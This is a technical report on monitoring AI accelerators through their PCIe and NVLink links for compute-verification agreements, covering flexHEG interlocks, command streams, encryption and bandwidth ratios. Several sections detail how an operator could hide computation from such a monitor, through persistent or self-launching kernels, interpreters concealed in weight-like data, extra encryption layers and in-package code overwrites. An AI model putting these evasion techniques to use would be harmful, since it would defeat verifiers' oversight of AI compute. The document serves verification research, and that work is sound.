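# What a Monitor on an AI Accelerator's PCIe and NVLink Connections Can and Cannot See

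## Accelerator packages, their links and the monitor placed between them

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work in training and running neural networks. Most accelerators in use are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA, though Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and others have their own designs. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips at once, and very few companies can make them, so people who want to verify agreements about AI tend to start with the chips. Some proposals would put a small trusted processor on the connections that carry data into and out of each accelerator, to check whether the traffic matches the owner's account of the computation. The layout of the hardware determines how much of an accelerator's activity reaches those connections, and therefore how well this can work.

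### Inside the package

The arithmetic happens in circuits that NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers. According to NVIDIA, Rubin, its data-centre GPU for 2026, has 896 of them, four in each of 224 units called streaming multiprocessors. Each multiprocessor also has a very small, very fast memory for the numbers in immediate use.

These units lie on a die, a single piece of silicon. Chip-making equipment can expose only a limited area at once, and Rubin needs more than that, so it consists of two dies of about the maximum size, joined by a fast link. The pair works as one GPU, which has caused some confusion over counting. According to Lockwood's notes on the hardware, NVIDIA announced in 2025 that it would start naming its racks after the number of dies, which would have made a rack of 72 GPUs an "NVL144", but it was still using "NVL72" in January 2026. A treaty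 that limits the number of "GPUs" in a cluster should therefore define the term.

Model weights, the learned numbers that define a neural network, can run to hundreds of gigabytes, too much to fit on the compute dies. They are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the dies. Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* puts the capacity at up to 288 GB for one Rubin GPU. The stacks sit this close to the dies because of their wiring. According to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, a single HBM3E stack needs more than a thousand wires to the processor next to it, too dense for any circuit board, so the dies and stacks share a finely wired base called the interposer. The stacks also have to lie directly along the edge of the compute silicon. They take up two of its four edges, leaving the other two for everything that goes off the package.

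The package is the sealed unit that holds the dies, the memory stacks (HBM) and the base they share. A monitor outside the package can see the traffic leaving through one pair of edges. It cannot see traffic between the dies and the HBM, which stays inside the package.

### The links, and the CPU that directs the work

A host link connects the accelerator to the CPU that directs it. This is usually PCIe, which servers also use for storage and network cards, but some newer machines use something else. In the Vera Rubin NVL4, for example, a variant of NVLink connects four Rubin GPUs to two NVIDIA CPUs. Standard NVLink connects accelerators to each other and is several times faster than PCIe. A network card connects the server to the rest of the data centre.

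*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how these parts fit together in a GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled system with 72 of NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation GPUs. Each board carries two GPUs, a CPU and two network cards. NVLink connects every GPU to a set of switches in separate trays, so that any GPU can reach any other at high speed. A group of GPUs connected this way is called a scale-up domain. The network cards connect the system to others through a backend network. A separate frontend network carries traffic to the internet and to storage, and another network is used to manage the machines.

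Work on an accelerator begins with a command from the CPU. Kuckuk (2024), in slides for a university course on GPU programming, draws the two as separate devices, each with its own memory, connected by PCIe. The CPU copies input data across the link into the accelerator's HBM, launches a kernel (a program that runs on the accelerator), and waits. When the kernel finishes, the CPU copies the results back. Each kernel is divided into many blocks of threads, and according to NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Programming Guide*, the GPU can run those blocks on any available multiprocessor, in any order. The launch command therefore crosses the link, but the detailed scheduling happens inside the GPU. Not every kernel needs data copied in and out, because data can stay in HBM for the next one. Network cards can also read HBM through direct memory access (DMA), without the CPU copying anything.

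### The flexHEG proposals

The fullest case for a checkpoint on these links comes from a series of papers on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024), proposed that every high-performance accelerator have an auxiliary secure processor, trustworthy inputs to that processor, a casing that detects intrusion and disables the chip, and its own power source. One of the inputs was an "accelerator interlock", which would require executable instructions to pass through the secure processor before loading into the accelerator. The intended rules ranged from capping the total operations in a training run to requiring that model weights travel only in encrypted form, readable by other flexHEG devices.

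David Dalrymple, who originated the concept, wanted a device that would need no supervisor. It would apply rules agreed among many states, have no software bugs or physical weak points, and not require any authority to know who owned it or where it was. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which Dalrymple co-authored, concluded that early versions could not meet this goal. A device cannot measure malicious intent on a chip, because intent is not a technical property, and nobody could justify trusting the protections that much before they had been widely used. Early devices would therefore need occasional physical inspection, which requires a register of who has which chips, so they could not offer the complete privacy Dalrymple wanted.

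The 2025 version, commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, therefore treats automatic enforcement as only one way to configure the hardware. The main alternative is verification alone, in which the operator of the chips (the prover) makes a claim about their use and another party (the verifier) checks it. The checking device is now called the guarantee processor, and "interlock" now means any flexHEG component on the main data path.

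The reason for choosing that path comes from *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report from the same month as the memo. They wrote that the secure processor would ideally have the accelerator's instructions, inputs and outputs, memory snapshots and usage statistics. But a GPU's design may be secret or too complicated to check, in which case an inspector has little reason to trust the figures the GPU generates about its own operation. Their fallback was to route everything that enters or leaves the chip through the secure processor, and to trust that processor's clock.

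Petrie and Aarne present this as the design's main advantage. An interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, so the manufacturer has less to disclose and the same monitor can be used sooner with a new kind of accelerator. The interlock can stop traffic as well as record it. When work is spread over many chips, the traffic also provides information that no single chip does. Each accelerator by itself may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications, but the data moving between them links a thousand such chips into one training run. If the interlocks encrypt that data and control the exchange of keys, the guarantee processors have a reliable map of which accelerators can communicate with each other.

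The drawback of an interlock is that it has to keep pace with the link and may need an upgrade whenever the links get faster, whereas a device that only measures something from the side, such as power draw, can stay in place for years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the NVLink traffic of an H100, an older NVIDIA GPU, would take the equivalent of about 3% of that chip's computing power. A less obvious drawback, which matters more here, is that a verifier who need not trust the inside of the black box also has no direct evidence of what happens there.

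### Four places for an interlock

Petrie and Aarne write that an interlock could be a block of circuitry on the accelerator die, a chiplet (a small separate die) near it, part of the HBM, or a separate external component that works as a network relay or switch. The inner positions give access to more data and make tampering harder, and designs exist for them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of security blocks through each accelerator, though their purpose there is to stop it from operating without a licence. *Guaranteeable Memory* (Petrie) proposes putting a chiplet beneath the memory stacks.

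Anything inside the package, however, needs the manufacturer's help and a new generation of chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to get such a change into all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier work, for a total of roughly four to eight years from when the manufacturer starts.

An external device can be added to existing machines and is likely to be easier to audit, as a separate chip with an open design. Its weakness, which Petrie and colleagues conceded in the interim report, is that the accelerator and the monitor can be separated. Anyone who diverts accelerators from the supply chain before the monitors are attached has unrestricted chips, unless the maker has cryptographically paired each accelerator with a particular monitor so that the accelerator will not run without it.

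The network card is probably the easiest component to convert into a monitor, and Amazon already uses it as a security boundary in its Nitro servers. But a network card alone can't monitor NVLink traffic within a scale-up domain, because that traffic doesn't pass through it. To capture all of an accelerator's external traffic, a monitor must also cover NVLink and the host link. From here on, this report discusses that complete external version, the interposed monitor.

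*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) moves the checkpoint further out still, to the boundary of the data centre, where taps compute a cryptographic fingerprint of everything that goes in or out. Unlike an interposed monitor, this design needs no processor that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues consider such trust very hard to establish against a capable adversary. They acknowledge, however, that a tap at the boundary catches the results of a hidden workload on their way out and does not directly prevent the workload.

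### What the monitor has to establish, and against whom

A verifier may want to check how much computation went into a model. For example, a developer may want to show that a training run stayed below some number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual unit of computation. The verifier may also want to check that the model now serving customers is the one that passed its evaluation, which accelerators belong to a cluster, and that the cluster has only a low-bandwidth connection to anything else.

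Petrie and colleagues propose that the guarantee processors issue signed receipts recording how many operations devices A, B and C each contributed to a result K. To keep the details private, the devices can add up these counts and report only that K took fewer operations than the limit. Receipts can also show that no forbidden training run took place in a data centre, if they account for its full capacity and none of the work they describe went into such a run.

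An operator could bypass the monitor by running a cable around it, so the accelerator and monitor are placed together in a secure enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see afterwards that someone has broken in. Seals and cameras like those used by nuclear inspectors might be enough. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, such as a conductive mesh whose electrical resistance changes when it breaks. When the sensors detect tampering, the enclosure immediately erases the cryptographic keys or permanently disables the accelerator, perhaps with a surge from charged capacitors.

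The casing may hold one chip or a whole rack, and it has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Large enclosures are quicker to design, but a single break-in exposes many accelerators, and frequent failures are harder to repair when nobody is supposed to open the box. Petrie and Aarne point to Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. They also think that a nation state could probably defeat the best enclosures of 2025, though they could not easily estimate the cost per device.

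How strong the casing must be depends on the operator. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to escape detection, from overt ones, who cheat openly. They class a company under domestic regulation as covert. It would have to limit the scheme to a few trusted employees, although dozens of people knew that Volkswagen was rigging its emissions tests. A state that wants to stay in a treaty is also covert, but it could assign hundreds of specialists to the job and may have helped design the monitor. Tamper evidence with random inspections gives both a reason to comply. A state that leaves the treaty no longer cares whether its seals are intact. It could assign thousands of experts to strip the monitors from its entire stock, so the enclosure has to disable each accelerator before they get in. Against such a state, the monitor's ability to block traffic matters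 much more than its records.

Even if the enclosure holds and the monitor records the time, direction, size and contents of every transfer on every external link, what happened inside the package must still be inferred. Petrie and Aarne's method for counting operations across a cluster assumes that each interlock already has an up-to-date log of the FLOPs its accelerator has performed. They suggest getting this log from performance counters, a scan of the kernels or power use. The counters are part of the black box, and power does not travel over the data links. Kernels generally arrive over a link, but their code is evidence of what the accelerator did only if the accelerator runs it as written.

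Which statements about a computation follow from a complete record of the traffic on the links? A statement strictly follows if it is true of every computation the hardware could have carried out while producing exactly that traffic.

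## Listing what crosses the links and what stays inside

A designer can start by following a workload one event at a time and noting which link, if any, each piece of data takes. Training and text generation use the links differently, so each needs its own trace. The example here is a language model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, or 16 GB in all, which represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 4,096 numbers.

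### One training step

Before the first step, the CPU copies the compiled kernels, and usually the weights, into the accelerator's HBM. A model trained from scratch may need no weight transfer, because a kernel can generate its random starting weights on the accelerator from a short seed.

Each step begins with a batch of text crossing the host link. Eight sequences of 4,096 tokens make 32,768 tokens, or 131 kilobytes at four bytes each. The CPU also sends the commands that launch the kernels.

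In the forward pass, the accelerator turns the tokens into activations, the intermediate results that each layer of the network passes to the next. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of these activations as B × T × d × s, where B is the number of sequences, T the tokens in each, d the numbers per token and s the bytes per number. For the example batch, that is 268 megabytes between one layer and the next, about two thousand times the size of the incoming tokens. The accelerator also reads the 16 GB of weights from HBM. The backward pass works back through the layers to compute gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. There is one gradient per weight, so at two bytes each they occupy another 16 GB. Finally, the optimiser uses the gradients to update the weights.

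All of this can happen inside one package, because a model this small fits on a single current accelerator together with its gradients and optimiser data. The host link then carries tokens and commands to the accelerator and a figure for the model's error back, and NVLink carries nothing.

Avesani and colleagues distinguish the size of these blocks of numbers from network traffic. The blocks become traffic only when the developer divides the work among accelerators, and the method of division determines which blocks cross the links. In data parallelism, every accelerator has a full copy of the model and works on different text, so the accelerators must combine their gradients. In pipeline parallelism, each accelerator has some of the layers and passes activations to the next. Tensor parallelism splits each layer, so the accelerators exchange partial results within it. Mixture-of-experts models,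 which use only some of their weights for each token, add traffic from routing tokens to the right accelerator. Large training runs usually combine several of these methods. According to Avesani and colleagues, developers' technical reports often omit the method of division and the placement of the accelerators, so a verifier would have to get these from the prover's declaration or infer them from the traffic.

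### One generated token

When the model generates text, its weights are normally in HBM already. The accelerator first processes the user's whole prompt and stores an attention cache, which holds intermediate results for each token that the model will need for every later one. It then produces one token at a time. For each token, the CPU launches the kernels, and the accelerator reads the weights and the cache from HBM, adds an entry to the cache and picks the next token. The accelerator only has to send the CPU the token's four-byte number. In some software the CPU picks the token instead, so the accelerator sends it a score for every token in the vocabulary.

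If several accelerators share the model, activations also cross NVLink, but each exchange carries only 4,096 numbers, or 8 kilobytes, per token. The cache usually stays on the accelerator. It crosses a link in bulk in serving systems that move it to the CPU's memory when a conversation pauses, or that process prompts on one group of accelerators and generate replies on another.

The table combines the two traces. Its host-link column includes traffic to network cards, which usually reaches the accelerator over PCIe as well.

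| Event | Host link | NVLink | Form on the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel code | At start-up | No | Compiled instructions |
| Weight load | Once per model, unless the accelerator generates the starting weights | If one accelerator passes copies to others | All the weights, in bulk |
| Input tokens | Every batch or prompt | Rarely | A few bytes per token |
| Launch command | For each kernel, or for a whole group | No | Addresses, sizes and settings |
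| Weight reads | No | Only if each accelerator stores a share of the weights and fetches the rest | Blocks of weights |
| Activations | Only between servers | Only if accelerators split the model | B × T × d numbers per exchange |
| Attention cache | If software moves it to CPU memory or another server | If software moves it to another accelerator | Stored results for each earlier token |
| Gradients | Between servers, or if the CPU runs the optimiser | Between copies of the model | One number per weight |
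| Optimiser update | Only if the CPU runs it | If each accelerator updates a share of the weights | Updated weights |
| Output | Yes | No | Token numbers, error figures, saved copies of the weights |

The whole model passes a monitor only when the weights are loaded, so that is the natural time to hash them. Some rows depend on the hardware. For example, if the CPU and accelerator share a coherent link, the accelerator can read weights directly from the CPU's memory without copying them first.

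The last column gives the form that honest traffic takes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) warns that a prover could encode a forbidden model or dataset in inputs and outputs that look harmless. A cluster can also generate its own training data instead of receiving it from outside.

### How a command reaches the accelerator

The launch command deserves a closer look, because it is the monitor's most direct evidence that a computation has begun. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, reconstructed its path on an NVIDIA A40. NVIDIA publishes the part of its driver that runs inside the operating system, but the part that writes most of the commands is closed. They modified the open part so that the CPU stopped each time the closed part notified the GPU of new work, and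 then they read what it had just written. The sequence goes like this:

1. The driver writes commands into a buffer in memory, which NVIDIA calls a pushbuffer.
2. It adds an eight-byte entry to a circular queue, giving the address and length of the new commands.
3. It writes the number of that queue's channel to the doorbell, a register on the GPU that exists to signal new work.
4. The GPU reads the queue entry, fetches the commands from the buffer and passes them to its compute or copy units.
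5. When the work finishes, the GPU writes an agreed value to an agreed memory address, sometimes with a timestamp. The CPU checks that address to find out whether it can go on.

On their machine, the queue was in the GPU's memory and the command buffer was in the CPU's. A monitor on PCIe would therefore record two small writes from the CPU, followed by a read request from the GPU and a reply containing the commands. A monitor that inspected only the writes would miss the commands.

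Command buffers can also contain data. For copies of less than 24 KiB, the driver put the data inside the command buffer. For larger copies, it gave only the source and destination addresses, and a dedicated copy engine on the GPU moved the data separately. At four bytes per token, a prompt of up to about 6,000 tokens would be small enough for the driver to include in the command buffer. A monitor has to parse the buffer to find the prompt, and many of the buffer's fields have no public documentation.

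### When launch commands become rare

Not every kernel needs its own launch, so a monitor can't count kernels by counting launches. Each launch takes CPU time, which gives programmers good reason to send fewer, whether or not they have anything to hide.

CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, lets a program record a sequence of kernels and copies as a graph and launch the whole graph at once. This is useful when a sequence repeats many times, as in a training loop. Yan and colleagues tested it with chains of up to 2,000 short kernels. Launching the longest chain took 45,476 bytes of commands, several doorbell writes and 209 microseconds of CPU time under CUDA 11.8, compared with 2,216 bytes, one doorbell write and 5.9 microseconds under CUDA 13.0.

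A chain of one kernel already took 340 bytes under CUDA 13.0, so each further kernel added less than one byte on average, too little to hold even the address of its code. The program sends the details beforehand, in a separate upload that it can reuse for many launches. A monitor must therefore record the upload and match each later launch to it. Without that match, the launch shows only that some prepared work has begun.

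CUDA also lets a running kernel start other kernels, which NVIDIA calls dynamic parallelism. The first launch crosses the host link, but the later ones happen inside the GPU, and their number can depend on data in HBM.

A programmer can write a kernel that runs indefinitely. It repeatedly checks a place in memory for new work and does any it finds, so one launch command could cover weeks of computation. If the CPU supplies each task, the tasks still cross the host link, but they look like ordinary data. If the kernel produces its own next task, for example by feeding each generated token back into the model, nothing has to cross a link until the program needs the result.

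### Whether the kernel ran as written

Even if the monitor has a copy of every kernel that entered the accelerator and a record of every launch, inferring what the accelerator did requires several assumptions.

According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a CUDA launch contains a small structure that gives the dimensions of the job, the registers and memory it needs, and the addresses of the kernel's code and arguments. The code itself went into HBM earlier, when the program started. A monitor can match the address to the code only if it has followed every earlier copy and knows how the GPU's addresses map to physical memory. Yan and colleagues could look this up because they controlled the machine. Another kernel could also overwrite the code after it arrived, and that write would stay inside the package. Gu and colleagues list code injection among the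 attacks researchers have carried out on NVIDIA GPUs.

Even unaltered code doesn't fully determine what a kernel does, because the data may determine how many times a loop runs or which branch the kernel takes. In the extreme case, the kernel is an interpreter, a general program that reads its real instructions from a block of numbers that could look just like weights.

The verifier also has to trust that the hardware executes each instruction as described. Baker and colleagues propose testing this by rerunning a random sample of the logged kernels on chips that both sides have secured. The completion signal doesn't help much, since it proves only that the accelerator wrote the expected value to the expected address.

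Baker and colleagues describe two ways to check that a cluster ran only the declared program, though they call the overall task an unsolved problem. The verifier could start from the declared source code, work out what kernels and data it should produce, and compare these with the log. Or it could start from the log and try to reconstruct the source code. For now, the verifier can use a log of kernels to show that the prover sent code consistent with its declaration, and to catch a prover who sends something obviously different.

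### Why an outside device cannot tap the memory

The weight reads, cache updates and optimiser steps would be much better evidence of what ran. On a single accelerator, though, they never leave the package, which has no internal cable or socket where a device could be inserted.

Baker and colleagues judge that taps at the level of individual chips, including on HBM and NVLink, would be "very difficult", because they would mean replacing or modifying some of the most advanced parts in the machine, which carry terabytes per second. HBM is harder still to tap because it shares a package with the processor, and NVLink because the technology is proprietary. The NVLink half of an interposed monitor is therefore a serious engineering problem and probably needs NVIDIA's cooperation. Taps further out, on network cards or switches between servers, are easier to build because the speeds are nearer 100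 GB/s and the specifications are more open, but they miss more of the traffic.

A laboratory could open the package and probe the wires. Gu and colleagues note that the dense layers make this hard and that the attempt is likely to destroy the chip. An attacker who wants one secret from one chip might accept that risk, but a monitor has to work on thousands of chips that stay in use.

The one way to read the contents of HBM from outside is to request them over PCIe by DMA. NVIDIA supports such reads by third-party devices. Petrie and Aarne caution that a sophisticated operator may be able to fake the replies, which pass through several components, and that NVIDIA's confidential computing currently blocks the reads. Even a genuine reply shows only what memory held at one moment, not what the accelerator read or wrote between requests.

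Data volume is a problem on any link. Baker and colleagues calculate that the data from a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. A real monitor would therefore have to process traffic as it passes or keep random samples. Sampling works well against a violation that makes up much of the traffic, but badly against a single short transfer.

### Encryption on PCIe

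Confidential computing can prevent a monitor on the PCIe link from reading the data that crosses it. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have offered this feature since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to protect a cloud customer's data from whoever owns the machine. The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts. Most of the GPU's memory becomes a protected region, which holds the data unencrypted so the GPU can compute with it. Data moving between the two passes through a staging buffer in ordinary memory. The sender encrypts the data before putting it in the buffer, and the receiver decrypts it after taking it out, so PCIe carries only the encrypted version.

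NVIDIA designed this encryption to protect against an attacker who watches the PCIe bus, and a monitor is in the same position as that attacker. Without the keys, it can see little more than the size, time and direction of each transfer.

In experiments on an H100, Gu and colleagues found 44 separate keys and six paths by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the path to the GPU's management processor, NVIDIA encrypts the contents of each message but leaves the sequence numbers, queue positions and message lengths readable to a monitor. A monitor can often identify a command whose message takes up more than one slot in the queue. The commands that wipe freed memory are signed but not encrypted, so a monitor can read them. The channel that sets up secure memory management also exposes its queue entries and completion signals. Timing can reveal a transfer's size even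 when its contents are hidden. In a log of 4,394 transfers to and from the management processor, those of 4,096 bytes took visibly longer than those of 256 bytes or less.

Most of this is housekeeping. A verifier would care much more about the CUDA path, which carries the weights, kernel code, arguments and launch structures. The software on this path is closed, so Gu and colleagues could only observe which keys it obtained. They infer that everything sensitive on the path must be encrypted, but they label this as speculation. They conclude in their slides that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

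Building a monitor around these leaks would be unwise, because a driver update could remove them. Gu and colleagues reported them to NVIDIA and recommended fixes. PCIe is also gaining encryption on the link itself, which would cover control traffic as well as data and eliminate the staging buffer. Linux added initial support for this in February 2026. Gu and colleagues report that, according to NVIDIA's notes for its 590 driver, both Hopper and the newer Blackwell generation still used staging buffers.

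### Encryption on NVLink

Whether NVLink traffic is encrypted depends on the GPU generation. On eight-GPU Hopper systems, confidential computing runs in a mode called Protected PCIe, which encrypts traffic to the CPU. According to NVIDIA's announcement, this mode leaves NVLink unencrypted to improve performance. A monitor that could physically tap NVLink on these machines could therefore read the activations and gradients, even with confidential computing on.

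Blackwell has encryption hardware in NVLink. NVIDIA lists confidential computing with NVLink encryption across up to eight GPUs for its HGX B200 and B300 systems. Software support came later. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, one user found that NVLink disappeared when they turned on confidential computing with eight GPUs, and was promised support in a later release. A user then confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590 driver. Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to the whole rack. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) describes every bus in the rack as encrypted in transit.

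On the newest machines, turning on confidential computing hides the contents of both PCIe and NVLink traffic from a monitor without the keys. Operators may do this just to protect their weights from theft, so a verifier could not treat encryption as a sign of cheating.

Baker and colleagues suggest two ways around this. If the hardware allows it, the prover could disclose the keys only to checking chips that it still oversees, so the verifier never has the raw data. Otherwise, the prover could leave confidential computing off in normal operation and turn it on for occasional tests of a small fraction of the hardware. The second option gives up much of the security that operators want from the feature.

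Even a monitor that has the link's keys may be unable to read the traffic, because an operator can add another layer of encryption in its own software. The CPU encrypts the weights before sending them, and a kernel decrypts them once they are in HBM, so removing the link's encryption gives the monitor only more ciphertext. The verifier could require that all traffic be readable, or it could look for decryption routines among the kernels, which again raises the problem of checking what a kernel does.

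### Two devices built for PCIe

Researchers have built working devices that sit between a CPU and its accelerators, though for a different purpose. *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller meant to bring confidential computing to accelerators that lack it. The controller is a programmable chip between the server's PCIe bus and the accelerator. Every PCIe packet has a header that gives its type, sender, destination and the memory address concerned. The controller compares these with a table of rules to decide whether to block the packet, decrypt it and check its integrity, check its integrity only, or let it through unchanged. The accelerator receives unencrypted data over a short internal connection, inside a sealed chassis with pressure and temperature sensors.

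This device is close to what a verifier would want. The controller has the keys and can read each packet's contents. It worked with five accelerators from NVIDIA, Tenstorrent and Enflame without changes to their drivers, and it reduced performance by 0.05% to 5.67% across a range of language models. These results support the flexHEG case for treating the accelerator as a black box.

ccAI protects the customer's virtual machine from the rest of the server and relies on software inside that virtual machine to encrypt the data and coordinate with the controller. In verification, however, the party running the virtual machine is under suspicion. ccAI also sorts packets by their headers, so it can tell that a packet carries data from an authorised sender to a permitted address, but it does not determine what a kernel inside the packet will compute.

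HETEE, an earlier design, gives the trusted device more control. Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2019), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment*, put a security controller, PCIe switches and ordinary accelerators in a tamper-resistant box. By changing the routes in the switches, the controller can take an accelerator away from the host server, reset it to clear its memory, and use it for a protected job, then return it the same way. During the job, the host submits encrypted and signed code and data to a queue, and the controller runs the drivers and launches the kernels itself. In tests on a partial prototype, the design reduced throughput by an average of 12.34% when running neural networks and 9.87% when training them.

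A monitor built like this would issue commands itself, so it would not need to reconstruct them from PCIe packets. It could also refuse to launch a kernel that the parties had not approved. But the trusted device would have to run NVIDIA's large and partly closed driver software, which would make it much harder to audit than a packet filter.

Both designs work on PCIe alone, so neither would catch traffic over NVLink. Both also rely on trustworthy firmware in the accelerator. Zhu and colleagues need it for the reset to clear the memory, and Wang and colleagues explicitly trust the hardware vendor. A state checking a rival's accelerators may be unwilling to trust the firmware or the vendor, especially if the rival designed the accelerators.

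## Comparing memory bandwidth with link bandwidth

Most of the events in the two traces happen inside the package, but a list of events doesn't show how uneven the split is. The ratio of an accelerator's HBM bandwidth to the bandwidth of its external links gives a first estimate. An H100 can move 3.35 TB/s to and from memory and 0.9 TB/s over NVLink, a ratio of about 3.7. If it used both at full speed, about 21% of the bytes it moved would cross NVLink, where a monitor could record them.

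### Where the bandwidth figures come from

Bandwidth is the number of data wires multiplied by the speed of each. AMD's current accelerator, the MI455X, has 12 stacks of memory. According to the hardware site ServeTheHome, the stacks connect to the processor through 24,576 data wires, each carrying roughly 7.6 gigabits per second. The product, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes, is about 23.3 TB/s, which matches AMD's figure.

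A full-width fifth-generation PCIe connection has only 16 lanes in each direction. Each lane carries 32 gigabits per second, about four times as much as one of AMD's memory wires, but together the 16 lanes carry only 64 GB/s. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists the same kind of connection for Rubin, although in the rack-scale system a faster coherent link also connects each GPU to a CPU.

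Makers usually add both directions together when they advertise a link's bandwidth. Fifth-generation PCIe is therefore advertised as "128 GB/s", and the H100's 0.9 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth is 0.45 TB/s in each direction. HBM reads and writes take turns on the same wires, so all of the H100's 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth can be used for reads. A comparison between reading memory and sending data out should therefore use half the advertised link figure, which doubles the H100's ratio of memory bandwidth to NVLink bandwidth to 7.4. Either comparison is fine, but mixing them produces an error of a factor of two.

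Confusing bits with bytes can cause a bigger error. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives the speed of the links between its chips as 19.2 terabits per second, which is 2.4 terabytes per second. Rubin's memory bandwidth is 19.2 terabytes per second, eight times as much.

The table gives bandwidths in TB/s, and the link figures are the sum of both directions. "Accelerator link" means NVLink or the manufacturer's equivalent, and a dash marks a missing figure.

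| Accelerator | HBM capacity | HBM bandwidth | Die-to-die link | Accelerator link | PCIe | HBM ÷ accelerator link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 (80 GB version) | 80 GB | 2.04 | One die | 0.6 | 0.064 | 3.4 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 | One die | 0.9 | 0.128 | 3.7 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 192 GB | 8 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.128 | 4.4 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 | – | 3.0 | 0.128 | 6.4 |
| AMD MI455X | 432 GB | 23.3 | – | 3.6 | – | 6.5 |
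| Google TPU 8t (training) | 216 GB | 6.5 | – | 2.4 | – | 2.7 |
| Google TPU 8i (inference) | 288 GB | 8.6 | – | 2.4 | – | 3.6 |

The Rubin row uses NVIDIA's revised specification, which lists 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth. NVIDIA's preliminary datasheet from June 2026 listed 22 TB/s and 3.6 TB/s, with the same computing speed. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported at the end of October that the company had quietly edited the specification. NVLink bandwidth fell by a larger share than memory bandwidth, so the ratio of memory bandwidth to NVLink bandwidth rose slightly, from 6.1 to 6.4. The old figures still circulate widely, for example in VentureBeat's comparison of Rubin with Blackwell.

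The A100 and H100 figures match NVIDIA's datasheets, and CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* gives the B200's memory capacity and bandwidth. AMD labels its 3.6 TB/s link figure as bidirectional. Google's memory figures come from the table in heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. For links, this report's table assumes that Google still counts both directions in its bandwidth figures, as it did for its previous chip, Ironwood.

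Die-to-die bandwidth figures are scarce. NVIDIA gave 10 TB/s for Blackwell when it announced the chip in 2024, but its Rubin specification has no equivalent. Blackwell's die-to-die link is faster than its memory because each die must be able to use the other's memory stacks as well as exchange results with it. A byte that one die reads from the other's memory crosses both the memory connection and the die-to-die link, so adding the 10 TB/s to the memory bandwidth would count some traffic twice.

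### Whether the ratio is rising

On NVIDIA's hardware, memory bandwidth has grown faster than link bandwidth. Between the A100 and Rubin, memory bandwidth grew about 9.4 times, NVLink bandwidth grew five times, and PCIe bandwidth doubled. A monitor for Rubin therefore has to handle five times as much NVLink traffic as one for the A100, but would record a smaller share of the total traffic. With every connection at full speed, NVLink's share falls from about 23% to about 14%.

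The rise isn't perfectly steady, because NVIDIA sometimes upgrades the memory mid-generation without changing the links. The H200, which is essentially an H100 with newer memory, has 4.8 TB/s of HBM bandwidth and a ratio of 5.3, which is higher than the later B200's. Choosing a different version of each chip would make the trend look steeper or flatter.

AMD's ratio has gone slightly the other way, falling from about 7.4 on the MI355X to 6.5 on its successor, the MI455X. According to AMD's white paper, the MI455X has about 2.9 times the memory bandwidth of the MI355X, which puts the MI355X at about 8 TB/s. The MI355X's seven links to other accelerators total a little under 1.1 TB/s. AMD more than tripled that link bandwidth in the MI455X, an increase that ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* attributes largely to the need for larger scale-up domains.

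Google's ratio of memory bandwidth to link bandwidth fell from about 6.1 on Ironwood to 2.7 on the TPU 8t, its eighth-generation training chip. XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8* notes that link bandwidth doubled between the two generations, and Tom's Hardware reports that the training chip has 11.5% less memory bandwidth than Ironwood. Working backwards from the TPU 8t gives Ironwood about 7.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 1.2 TB/s of link bandwidth. Tom's Hardware, citing an analysis by Next Platform, attributes the slower memory to cost and manufacturing yield. Google says it doubled the link bandwidth on the inference chip to suit mixture-of-experts models.

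This could reverse with the next product. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists a TPU 8i Max as coming soon, with double the computing power, on-chip memory and HBM bandwidth of the TPU 8i. If its links stay at 2.4 TB/s, its ratio of memory bandwidth to link bandwidth will be about 7.2.

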